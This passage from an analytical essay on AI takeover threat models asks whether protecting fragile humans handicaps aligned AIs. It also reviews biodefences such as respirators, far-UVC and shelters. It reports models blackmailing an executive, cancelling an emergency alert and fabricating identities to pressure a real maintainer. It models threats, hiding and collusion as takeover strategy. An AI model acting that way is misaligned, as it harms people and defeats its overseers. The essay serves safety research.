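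The AI in Saklakov's model can only cooperate or take control, so it can't take hostages. Adding this option makes a takeover look much less attractive. Suppose a threat against people reduces the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% in each period. The AI's expected reward rises from about 50 units to about 91, compared with 99 for a takeover that is certain to succeed. A takeover would need a success rate of more than about 92% to do better, even if the conflict caused the AI no losses. A threat can therefore give a weak, patient AI most of the benefit of winning a war. This ignores the possibility that the threat would lead people to try harder to shut the AI down, which could make it worse off.

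The model has one AI and one group of people who act together. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs to future work, but conjectures that one AI with a reason to fight could upset the peace for all of them. If aligned AIs held most of the world's resources, takeovers would be harder, but other AIs could threaten the people whom the aligned AIs care about.

### Blackmail and pressure by current models

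AI models have threatened a fictional person in an experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known test, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of the runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

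The threat was a deterrent in Schelling's sense, because it was meant to stop the executive from doing something. The model had found out what he feared and could carry out the threat, and he could avoid the harm by leaving the model alone. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. This was an attack, because it would have removed the executive as an obstacle and gave him no choice.

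Anthropic designed the tests so that the models had few other ways to reach their goals, and it said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. All of these models are more than a year old. No AI was protecting the executive, so the tests give no evidence about how an aligned AI would respond to a threat against someone it served.

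In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was testing how well models could attack simulated computer networks. It gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they aren't independent.

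In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose maintainer had to approve any change. It created false identities to pressure him, including one that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that AISI said it had never before seen such severe, unprompted deception of a real person in the real world.

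The model needed the maintainer's consent and couldn't take it by force, so it tried to change his decision. But it relied on deceiving him and making him feel that others agreed, and it didn't threaten anything he valued. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour a severe form of dishonesty, and that by its count Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

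It is also unclear how well the model understood what it was doing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the model reasoning that the website was probably real, but the model seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. That makes the incident weaker evidence that a model would knowingly pressure a stranger. The maintainer was also deciding for himself, with no AI acting on his behalf, so the model was not trying to coerce an aligned AI by threatening someone that AI served.

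## Does the burden break competitive symmetry?

The claim that human fragility breaks competitive symmetry rests on four premises:

1. The aligned side has to protect people.
2. Protecting people takes more resources than attacking them.
3. The rival has nothing of its own that is equally expensive to protect.
4. The resulting disadvantage is large compared with the aligned side's lead in resources.
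5. Therefore, the aligned side can lose ground even if it starts with more resources.

If the first three premises are true, two sides with equal resources don't have equal prospects, because neither has a lead that could make up for the disadvantage. The fourth premise determines whether fragility also matters in a case like Christiano's, where people start with 99% of the world's resources.

Christiano accepts that fragility is a disadvantage. He thinks the contest looks symmetric only "if you squint kinda hard", but he considers the strategy-stealing assumption a good enough approximation to work with. Some critics start from much the same list of ways the assumption fails and conclude that it is more or less false. They point out that an unaligned AI can use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people, who can do little of the kind in return. It can also follow one good plan, while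 people argue about what they want and hold back because of laws, customs and taboos. Precautions such as keeping a human in the loop may also make the aligned side's AIs less capable.

The two camps mostly agree on the disadvantages but not on their combined size. Suppose there are five, and each takes away 10% of the human side's remaining strength. The human side keeps about 59%. A lead of 99 to 1 becomes 58 to 1, which is still 98% of the total, but a lead of 60 to 40 becomes a deficit of 35 to 40, or 47% of the total. Christiano's approximation could therefore be good enough for his own example and badly wrong in a close contest.

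### People as a liability and as an asset

An aligned AI might win the contest by concentrating on gathering influence instead of defending people. But in the comments on Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that most people would take much comfort in defeating a misaligned AI that had killed 90% of them. An AI that accepted such a victory would not be doing what its principals want.

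People also help the side that protects them. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) lists a defender's possible advantages, including legal access to money, manpower and communication channels, public credibility, and the cooperation of the authorities. These could offset part of the burden, but people's money and work are easy to count twice, because the aligned side's share of the world's resources already includes them. Legal authority and public trust are harder to value in money, so they are more likely to add to that share. For example, if a rival needs a building permit or a bank account, officials who know what it is can refuse.

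The unaligned AI may need people too. In one scenario that otto.barten and Martin describe, an AI escapes from its developers early and then pays or blackmails people to build robots or do other tasks for it. Until the robots are ready, the AI can't kill everyone without losing its workforce. This dependence gives little protection to people the AI doesn't need, and it ends once machines can do the work. By then, human labour would also be worth less to the aligned side, but people would need just as much protection.

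### Whether defence costs more than attack

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is optimistic about defence. He argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world if it had existed in its present form 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah state. Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Better AI will make both attackers and defenders more effective, so he expects that people can keep roughly the present order if defenders keep a dominant share of the computing power. He says the ratio of defenders' to attackers' computing power needed for safety might change but would not be infinite.

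North Korea is an imperfect comparison, because, unlike an unaligned AI, it has a population that other states can threaten.

In the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak and Greenblatt roughly estimated the ratio of defenders to attackers needed against biological threats. Barak thought that 5,000 experts working to foresee and prepare for attacks would have a good chance against 50 experts trying to cause as much damage as possible. Greenblatt thought it could take more than 5,000 to keep deaths from one kind of engineered threat below 30%, and that the ratio could be well over 100 during some intermediate period of technological development. At that ratio, even a rival with 1% of the world's resources would gain ground by attacking. These are guesses in a forum thread, and Barak says he isn't a biology expert.

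Greenblatt also guesses that defence would not be at a substantial disadvantage once technology approaches its limits, although people might then need extreme protection, such as living inside high-security laboratories. If so, the most dangerous time would be after new weapons arrive but before defences against them are complete.

They also disagree about very large attacks. Barak thinks killing 99% of people would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt thinks it would be more like twice as hard. Barak's evidence is that terrorists find it much harder to kill a thousand people in one attack than in many small ones, but Greenblatt replies that terrorists may not be trying to kill as many people as they can.

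Greenblatt gives an example of how an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources could end up dominant. If it destroys 99.95% of its adversaries, the survivors have about 0.05% of the original resources, half as much as the AI, which can then outgrow them. This works only if the attack destroys machines and factories along with their owners.

### One gap or several layers

The weakest-link problem applies to kinds of attack as well as to places. otto.barten and Martin argue that the whole defence fails if attackers win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover, which they call the "single domain theorem". The outcome therefore depends on whether such a domain exists. They guess that biology currently favours attackers strongly and computer security favours them moderately, but they call their estimates for the separate domains speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.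 They also used AI to help write the report, so it is weak evidence for any particular estimate.

How well several imperfect defences protect people depends on how they are arranged. If there are five independent defences that each work 80% of the time, an attacker that has to get past all five succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. But if each defence guards a different route and the attacker tries every route, it gets through at least one about 67% of the time.

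otto.barten and Martin illustrate the safer arrangement with a fictional AI that manages logistics. It passes its developers' tests and then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Security software notices unusual traffic, a separate monitoring system notices how much computing power it is using, and people shut it down. The AI has to go through several stages, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice it. A fast attack that needed only one stage would leave far fewer chances.

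Another commenter on Barak's essay expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into about five years, producing many lethal technologies that the aligned side would have to cope with. Barak answers that aligned AIs, if they dominate, would discover each technology first and have time to prepare. The commenter counters that people 200 years ago couldn't have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth even if they had seen it coming. So early discovery helps only if the aligned side can build the defence before its rival builds the weapon.

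### What the rival has to protect

In the earlier model, the rival attacks people and the aligned side only defends. If the aligned side can also attack the rival's factories, computers and power supplies, a large lead becomes much more useful. The following calculation adds these attacks to the model, again with illustrative numbers.

Let *L* be the aligned side's lead, *a*/*u*. The rival still spends *x* on attacks, and the aligned side has to spend *cx* to cancel them. The aligned side now also spends *y* on attacks of its own, and the rival has to spend *ry* to cancel those. The rival gains ground if

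(*a* − *cx* − *y*) / (*u* − *x* − *ry*) < *a* / *u*

Multiplying out, cancelling *au* and dividing by *u* gives

*x*(*c* − *L*) > *y*(*rL* − 1)

With equal resources, *L* is 1, and the condition becomes *x*(*c* − 1) > *y*(*r* − 1). Suppose each side has 50 units and uses 5 to attack. If *c* is 4 and *r* is 2, the aligned side ends up with 25 units and the rival with 35. If *r* is also 4, both end up with 25. So when resources are equal, matching attacks restore symmetry only if the rival's property takes as many resources to protect as people do.

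A side with a large lead doesn't need the rival to be so fragile, because equal losses take a much larger share of the smaller side's resources. Suppose the lead is 9 to 1, *c* is 12, and *r* is only 1, so the rival can cancel an attack on its machines by spending no more than the attacker did. The condition becomes 3*x* > 8*y*. If the aligned side spends more than three eighths as much on attacks as the rival does, the rival loses ground, even though protecting people takes twelve times the resources that attacking them does.

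So a majority might not have to copy its rival. Christiano suggests that people could do better than their 99% by coordinating to shut down unaligned systems. The critics' point that people can't do to an AI what it can do to them would then matter less, because people wouldn't need the same kind of attack.

The calculation assumes that the aligned side can find something to attack. If the rival hides so well that attacks rarely force it to use any resources, *r* is close to zero. When *r* is below 1/*L*, attacking the rival only weakens the aligned side's position. The aligned side also has to be willing and legally able to attack.

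### Laws that bind one side

The law may keep a defender from using its full strength. otto.barten and Martin argue that an AI under human control would have to obey the law, because the people or organisations behind it are liable for what it does. An unaligned AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it. In the copying argument, every group on the human side follows the rival's policy, but many of that policy's moves could be illegal for them.

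They compare a defensive AI with five kinds of human institution, each with different powers:

- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but may have few legal options outside them.
- A police force can act only in its own territory and only once somebody has broken a law.
- An army can act abroad under the laws of war, but its actions could start or widen a conflict, and it usually can't act against its own citizens.
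- A security service can act in secret, at home or abroad, but other states may retaliate if they find out.
- An AI that performs the functions of a government, or closely advises its leader, can do whatever the constitution allows.

An unaligned AI's owner might want it to take over, or might not believe it is dangerous. Without the owner's permission, perhaps only a police AI could stop it, and only after it had broken the law. If it could take over by manipulation alone, without breaking any law, the police could never stop it.

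otto.barten and Martin make these arguments about legal systems in general, without examining particular statutes. A side that controlled 99% of the world's resources could presumably change the law, but this would take time, and new powers could threaten the people they were meant to protect. otto.barten and Martin think such laws might be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger. So the burden of obeying the law depends partly on whether governments act before the conflict starts.

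Legal limits apply to an aligned side whether or not its principals are fragile, so they are an additional constraint, separate from the defensive burden. They can also make fragility matter more. In the calculation above, an aligned side that can't lawfully attack has to set *y* to zero, and the rival then gains ground whenever *c* exceeds *L*.

### An aligned AI that is months behind

So far, we have assumed that both sides can do equally much with each unit of resources. In practice, the unaligned side might have the more capable AI. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others described such a case in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which misaligned AIs take control and then kill nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied that protective technology could make this much harder. Kokotajlo (2025) agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that careful preparation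 could defeat any particular strategy for taking over by force. A rival company with a friendly AI could prepare fast enough.

But Kokotajlo thought that an aligned AI six months behind the leading AI would probably lose if progress were very fast. The leader might think of a strategy that the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

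Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because he expected both building large-scale physical infrastructure and an AI takeover to take years. He also thought Buterin's view should make people more optimistic about a world in which only one company solved alignment, and saw this as a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one.

Part of the disagreement is about what limits the attacker. If the limit is progress in AI research and the leader's abilities double every two months, an AI six months behind has an eighth of the leader's abilities. If they double once a year, it has about 71%. If the attacker is instead waiting for factories, a six-month software lag may matter very little. But an attack on people might need far fewer factories than a takeover, so Davidson's reason for optimism applies more to the control of territory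 and industry than to people's safety.

Kokotajlo also points out that protecting people is not enough to win. Even if superintelligent hackers couldn't break into France's electricity grid, he argues, France would still have to beat the leading AI's military, which would have the robots and drones of the world's largest economies. Even perfect protection would therefore not restore competitive symmetry, because people might survive while the aligned side lost nearly all its influence.

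### When no leading AI is aligned

If none of the leading AIs is aligned, people have no powerful AI to defend them, and the size of the burden matters much less. Lukas Finnveden, in the same exchange, expects that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Abram Demski raises the related problem that people would be relying on these same AIs to develop defensive technology, and the AIs could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

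Davidson suggests that a company could ask human experts and its AI separately for the most promising defences. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that the company's employees could agree on what such evidence meant. He says the public already finds it hard to tell whether an AI company is behaving reasonably or dangerously.

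People could also try to turn the AIs against one another. A commenter, GideonF, points out that if three misaligned AIs worked together, each might expect a third of the future, but one of them could side with people in exchange for 80%. Thane Ruthenis replies that people without enhanced abilities couldn't check or enforce such a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them.

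Davidson thinks people would have some advantages as dealmakers, because they could use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs that planned to break the law and seize power would find it harder to trust one another, as revolutionaries often do after they win. A few people could offer the AIs a deal without everyone's agreement, and an AI that cared little about getting ever more resources might accept a small share. Finnveden thinks the chance that people would make a credible offer of a large share of the future is below 50%, even if it would prevent a takeover. He also expects the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises.

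*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives another reason for pessimism, based on how well the parties can communicate. It compares people to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often and understand each other better, so each hears about the tribe's scheme and they make a deal without it. One commenter objects that AIs which care about people to some degree would naturally form a coalition around humanity's interests, their obvious common ground, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. This objection requires some AIs to be at least partly aligned, so it challenges the assumption of complete misalignment more than it offers a defence to people who face it.

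### Secrecy and surprise

A lead of 99 to 1 is of little use against a rival that nobody knows about. People could copy an AI's plan to destroy its opponents only if they knew they had an opponent. A small unaligned AI therefore has a strong reason to hide until it can win with one strike. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that if many groups had AI capable of improving itself, the first to attack would probably win, because it could hide while rapidly becoming more powerful.

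A surprise attack would be dangerous even in a contest between two groups of machines, because secrecy makes a first strike more likely to succeed. Human fragility makes the strike more damaging, since an AI can restart from a hidden copy but a dead person can't be restored.

The longer the warning, the less protection the aligned side has to maintain all the time. Suppose full protection takes *T* months to build at a steady rate, and it will have *w* months of warning, with *w* less than *T*. It can leave a fraction *w*/*T* of the work until the warning comes, so it has to keep the remaining 1 − *w*/*T* ready at all times. If full protection takes 20% of its resources and 12 months to build, three months' warning leaves a permanent burden of 15% of its resources, and nine months' warning leaves 5%.

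People might get a warning if an early rival attacks too soon. otto.barten and Martin suggest it might do so because it expects its developers to shut it down, or because it is mistaken or overconfident. They think people would plausibly face such attacks from AIs no more capable than humanity before facing stronger ones. Each failed attempt would show people what to defend against, if they survived it.

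Alternatively, an AI could wait, hide its goals and become part of the economy, and perhaps of the armed forces. People would then be wrong about the resource ratio. If they believed that they held 99% of the world's resources, but the hidden AI controlled half of that through the factories and computers it managed for them, they would actually be behind, 49.5 to 50.5. Even if they knew exactly how many resources defence would take, they still wouldn't know how exposed they were.

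### Where symmetry holds and where it fails

The table combines these conditions. Its cost ratios come from the model and the Cold War estimates, so it shows how the conditions interact but doesn't estimate how likely each case is. Every row except the last concerns an attack, and assumes that the two sides' AIs are about equally capable and that the rival uses up whatever resources it puts into attacking. A rival whose ordinary machines can also serve as weapons could wear down even a lead that looks safe in the table.

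| Aligned side's lead | Cost ratio *c* | Protection standard | Warning time | Does symmetry roughly hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | Up to about 20 | Most people survive and society keeps working | Long enough to finish the defences | Yes. The burden is at most about 20%, and the rival loses ground by attacking |
| 99 to 1 | Above 99 | Nearly everyone survives | Long enough to finish the defences | No, unless the aligned side can strike back |
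| 9 to 1 | Up to about 2 | Most people survive | Long enough to finish the defences | Yes. The burden is at most about 22% |
| 9 to 1 | About 12 | 90% survive | Long enough to finish the defences | Only if the aligned side can find and attack the rival's machines |
| 1 to 1 | Below 1 | Whatever such cheap defences can achieve | Long enough to finish the defences | Yes, and attacking weakens the rival |
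| 1 to 1 | Above 1 | Any | Long enough to finish the defences | Only if the rival's property is as expensive to protect as people are, and the aligned side attacks it |
| Any | Any | Any | None, because the rival is hidden | Only if the defences are already in place |
| Any | Any | Strict enough to make hostages valuable | Any | Only if the aligned side does not give in to threats |

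## Protecting people by hardening, dispersing or removing them

People can lower the defensive burden before a conflict starts by changing how or where they live. A *protective posture* is a standing arrangement that reduces the harm an attacker can do or what it can gain by threatening harm. Physical postures range from cleaner indoor air, which most people would hardly notice, to putting people into storage until the danger has passed. People both benefit from an aligned AI and give it instructions, and a posture that protects them in one role may not protect them in the other.

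### Cleaner air and the 18-fold estimate

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs kill most people with engineered diseases. To make such an attack harder, Buterin proposes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people equip buildings with filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light, install sensors that detect infections within hours, and strengthen their immune systems with treatments that local factories could make.

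He thinks these measures together could cut the spread of airborne diseases by "perhaps 10-20x". His rough breakdown is a factor of 4 from better air, 3 from infected people learning immediately that they need to quarantine, and 1.5 from immune support, which multiply to 18.

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, the usual figure is 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would reduce it to between 0.67 and 1. Below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, so a cut to exactly 1 leaves no margin. At 0.67, 100 infected travellers would lead to about 300 cases in total, including their own.

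Buterin offers the three factors as round numbers, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Assumption | Total reduction | People infected by each measles case |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures work everywhere | 18-fold | 0.67 to 1 |
| A fifth of transmission happens where the air is no cleaner | 11-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| The low end of Buterin's range | 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| No test recognises the infection | 6-fold | 2 to 3 |

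In the second row, the fourfold improvement applies to only 80% of transmission. The other 20% continues as before, perhaps in homes or on buses, so better air cuts total transmission to 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40% of what it was, a 2.5-fold cut instead of a fourfold one. In a simple epidemic model where each case still infects 1.6 people, the disease eventually reaches more than 60% of the population unless people take other measures.

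Immediate notice gives the threefold cut only if about two thirds of infections would otherwise happen after the carrier is warned, and if warned carriers then stay away from others. If the sensors missed a new pathogen, there would be no cut. An attacker could also aim for a pathogen more contagious than measles. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) expect engineered pathogens to be far more infectious than natural ones and to spread before people have symptoms.

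### How well better air works in practice

Engineers compare ways of cleaning air by *equivalent air changes*. One equivalent air change per hour removes as much live pathogen as replacing all the air in a room with clean air once an hour. In a well-mixed room, raising the rate from two changes an hour to about eight cuts airborne pathogens fourfold.

Lerner and colleagues report that opening windows and doors in eight hospitals gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, compared with the 12 that mechanical systems normally provide in high-risk hospital areas. During a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, raising the ventilation in classrooms to 14 or 15 changes an hour cut infections among close contacts by 97%. But heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive in most climates, and many modern office buildings have windows that don't open.

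Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills microbes and, within exposure limits, appears safe for skin and eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Studies of airborne microbes suggest that lamps of ordinary brightness can match the effect of dozens of air changes an hour. Their effect on illness is much less certain.

*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the lamps for six months in care homes in Vejle, Denmark. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in its bedrooms too, and ten carried on as usual. After adjusting for age, the researchers found 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in the home with lamps only in the common rooms. In the home with more lamps, the reduction was only 31%, with a margin of error from a 77% reduction to a doubling of infections.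 Pooling the two homes gives a 60% (2.5-fold) reduction, with a margin of error that just includes no effect.

Oddly, the home with more lamps benefited less. With a single home in each group and no random assignment, something else about the better-performing home could explain its result. For instance, its staff cleaned the common rooms daily, while staff in the home with more lamps cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from bacteria that the patient already carries. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they cite a randomised trial of older ultraviolet lamps in common rooms that found only 9% fewer acute respiratory infections.

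Infections can also spread through surfaces. *Ceiling-mounted far-UVC fixtures reduce the surface bioburden in occupied clinical areas* (Mogensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) found fewer microbes on surfaces in working clinics but did not measure whether fewer people fell ill. The same manufacturer was involved in this study.

A fourfold cut in the airborne germs in a room is quite plausible, but nobody has shown a fourfold cut in the spread of disease across a society. People also catch diseases at close range, and at home, where they spend hours with the same few people.

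Buildings would need these defences running all the time, because a pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone noticed it. Lerner and colleagues say that always-on measures must be cheaper to run than emergency ones, safe over years of exposure, and tolerant of missed maintenance. They think far-UVC is promising but don't consider its long-term safety settled, and for now they prefer portable air cleaners and ultraviolet lamps that light only the upper part of a room. Ultraviolet light can also start chemical reactions that worsen indoor air, so *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured by-products from commercial lamps in a small conference room.

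Always-on defences work on nearly any airborne pathogen, so installing them doesn't reveal to a strategic opponent which threat the defender fears most. This would ease the dilemma Powell describes, in which a defender risks exposing a weak point by protecting it.

### What respirators cost

Masks are the best-priced part of the picture. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *The four pillars* (2025), Snyder-Beattie proposes four layers of biological defence: protective equipment, pathogen-resistant buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures developed once an outbreak has started. He gives these figures for equipment that protects people's breathing:

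| Equipment | Protection factor | Price of one | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05 to $0.10 | $0.05 to $0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10 to 100 | $0.50 to $1 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Reusable rubber respirator | 100 to more than 1,000 | $20 to $80 | $0.10 to $0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | About 1 million | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 |

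Snyder-Beattie favours reusable respirators, which can work for six months without new filters. A protection factor of 100 means that 1% of particles get through. If two people both wear respirators that also filter outgoing breath, the factors multiply to 10,000. He thinks this may be enough to stop any disease that spreads through human breath.

But people have to take respirators off to eat and sleep. Suppose a disease is as contagious as measles at its worst, with each case infecting 18 others, and a tenth of transmission happens during meals and sleep. Even if respirators block all the rest, each case still infects 1.8 people. If two people's respirators together blocked only 99% of transmission while worn, instead of 99.99%, the number would be 1.96. The unprotected tenth matters far more than the quality of the filter, so people also need clean rooms to eat and sleep in.

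If a disease spreads only between people, homes could serve as clean rooms for those who stay in them. But some people would have to keep the power and water running, and Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that 12 million to 45 million Americans would have to go out to work to prevent collapse. He thinks a dedicated effort could stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027.

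Respirators now sell for around $50, though Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. He said they have a shelf life of 20 years. At that price and shelf life, one for every American would cost about $170 million a year, compared with the roughly $10 billion a year he says the country spends on missile defence. Even at $50 each and a shelf life of only ten years, a respirator for everyone on Earth would cost $40 billion a year, or about 0.03% of world output, compared with nearly 7% for the earlier illustration of $1,000 a year per person.

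People who wear these respirators mostly give up comfort. Snyder-Beattie admits that healthcare workers dislike them because they look frightening and muffle speech, and that moisture collects inside them. Beards also spoil the seal. He assumes that people would put up with all this if infection meant death. Many people probably wouldn't if the disease killed only a few of those it infected.

### Clean rooms and early warning

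Some threats would spread through contaminated soil and dust as well as breath, so avoiding other people would not be enough. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their citizens that would keep out biological agents, but these cover only about 0.2% of the world's people and would protect them only until the food ran out.

Snyder-Beattie wants to find out whether ordinary households could turn part of a building into a clean room within two weeks, using fans, improvised filters and common disinfectants. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter. The household versions are still mostly designs, but hospitals and laboratories already use filtered rooms, including rooms for mice that have no immune system. He estimates the research would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

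He also considers glycol vapour, the mist used in theatre fog machines. It has cut airborne microbes about 10,000-fold in sealed rooms, but he expects a reduction of about 30-fold in a normal room, where air flows in and out. American industry already makes large amounts of it. Ultraviolet lamps are much scarcer, and he doubts that they could be installed everywhere within two years.

Early detection gives people time to put on the respirators and seal the rooms. Snyder-Beattie aims to recognise any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of the world. If cases double every three days, it takes about nine doublings, or 27 days, to get from 0.1% to half of humanity. Detection at 1% would leave 17 days. If cases doubled every day, the 27 days would fall to nine. In 2025 he expected an existing project that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage to reach roughly the 1% level by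 the end of that year. He thinks an early version of a system aimed at 0.1% could cost under $100 million a year.

Two weeks of warning could be enough to improvise clean rooms, so most of that work could wait for an alarm, which would reduce the permanent burden. Two weeks is too short to manufacture supplies or ship them far, so respirators would have to be in place already, and a new vaccine would come much too late for the first wave.

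Buterin's threefold factor also requires a different kind of detection, because sewage tests can show that something is spreading in a city but not which people should stay at home that night.

### Cheap attacks and affordable defences

Biological defence looks far more expensive than attack. Snyder-Beattie compared the more than $1 billion that the United States spent on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a rough estimate of what a comparable virus might cost an attacker, and found that the defence cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That is far above the 99 to 1 ratio at which even Christiano's huge majority starts to lose ground.

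But a billion dollars is only about 0.003% of a year's output in the United States. To make this ratio a heavy burden, the rival would have to force the defender to pay repeatedly. A vaccine stops one disease, so defending against a thousand different pathogens might take a thousand vaccines and cost a trillion dollars. A respirator works against all of them, so the defender has a fixed cost per person instead of a cost that grows with every attack.

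Snyder-Beattie argues that even in a field where attack is much cheaper than defense, a defender who spends enough can sometimes still protect most people. He thinks this is true of biology and, at least until recently, was not true of nuclear weapons. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. If the attacker infects one person, the defender may not be able to save them, but can build a wall to protect the other nine. Microbes are too small to carry much energy, so they can't break through walls or good filters, and heat and ultraviolet light destroy them.

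If he is right, defence against disease could reach full coverage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's sense, though he is also trying to recruit people and money for the plan. His argument covers only disease. Buterin concedes that his biological argument doesn't cover very small armed drones, or organisms so alien that immune systems don't recognise them. He also concedes that a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a good chance of partial failure might discourage the AI from starting one.

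### Software that keeps people alive

Filters, water plants and hospitals all run on software, and an attacker who could take control of them wouldn't need to get a pathogen past them. One of Buterin's three conditions for successful defence is that the leading AI can't hack everyone's protective systems at once. (The others are that it doesn't control all police and physical security, and that it can't persuade people not to bother defending themselves.)

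Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders. He argues that developers with AI tools that find flaws, or that prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, can fix every flaw before release. This is the late stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, in which the defender has found them all. Buterin cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled.

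He expects bugs to persist in unimportant programs and wherever it is hard to describe what people want. He says neither applies to whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". That seems right for break-ins but less clear for accidents, since the correct behaviour of a ventilator or a city's water supply can be hard to specify, and an attacker might exploit a situation that the specification overlooked without breaking in.

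People would also have to trust the chips. Buterin wants factories to make critical hardware in ways buyers can check, and points to an existing project on verifiable hardware as a starting point. He doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. People would probably give up some convenience, since a small, thoroughly checked control system would have fewer features and change slowly.

### Spreading out and sealing off

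Buterin expects a robot economy to make far more goods locally, without global supply chains. Local production limits the damage a rival can do by attacking one place. If one factory makes a vital medicine for 100 regions, destroying it harms all of them. If each region has its own factory with 10% spare capacity, the rival could destroy nine factories and the remaining 91 could still supply everyone. People would have to build the spare capacity and give up any efficiency they would have gained from one big factory.

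Spreading out the people themselves is less clearly helpful. Each successful attack harms fewer people when the population is scattered, but there are more places to defend. Dispersal therefore makes it easier for society to continue but harder to save everyone. Scattered settlements are also harder to reach with medicine and guards, and most people don't want to leave their cities.

Shelters can be very cheap if the only goal is for some people to survive. Suppose 20 sealed refuges each hold 5,000 people at a hypothetical cost of $100,000 per person per year. The total is $10 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of world output. An attacker who wants to kill everyone has to break into all 20. If each refuge has a one in five chance of holding out, and their fates are independent, there is about a 1% chance that none survives. If they all share a design flaw, that chance may be 80%, so the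 refuges should have different designs and builders.

The residents would have to be inside before the attack, because there might be no warning. They would live for long periods on filtered air and stored food, with the same few thousand people. Crews could take turns, but opening the shelter for each change could let in contamination.

If the residents of a refuge have the authority to direct an aligned AI, the refuge protects the people who instruct it, but not the billions of people outside. The residents might still lose their influence. Viliam, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, argues that survivors underground could be ignored until they tried to do something, and would then be found. To win, they would have to build a stronger economy than the one above them. This is less of a problem if aligned AIs are still running outside on their behalf.

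### Cutting people off from persuasion

Filters and walls don't keep messages from reaching people. Limiting people's contact with others protects the instructions they give to AI from manipulation, though Christiano expects this to be a greater burden on them than physical isolation. It barely changes how hard it is to keep them alive, except by making them less likely to be talked out of protecting themselves.

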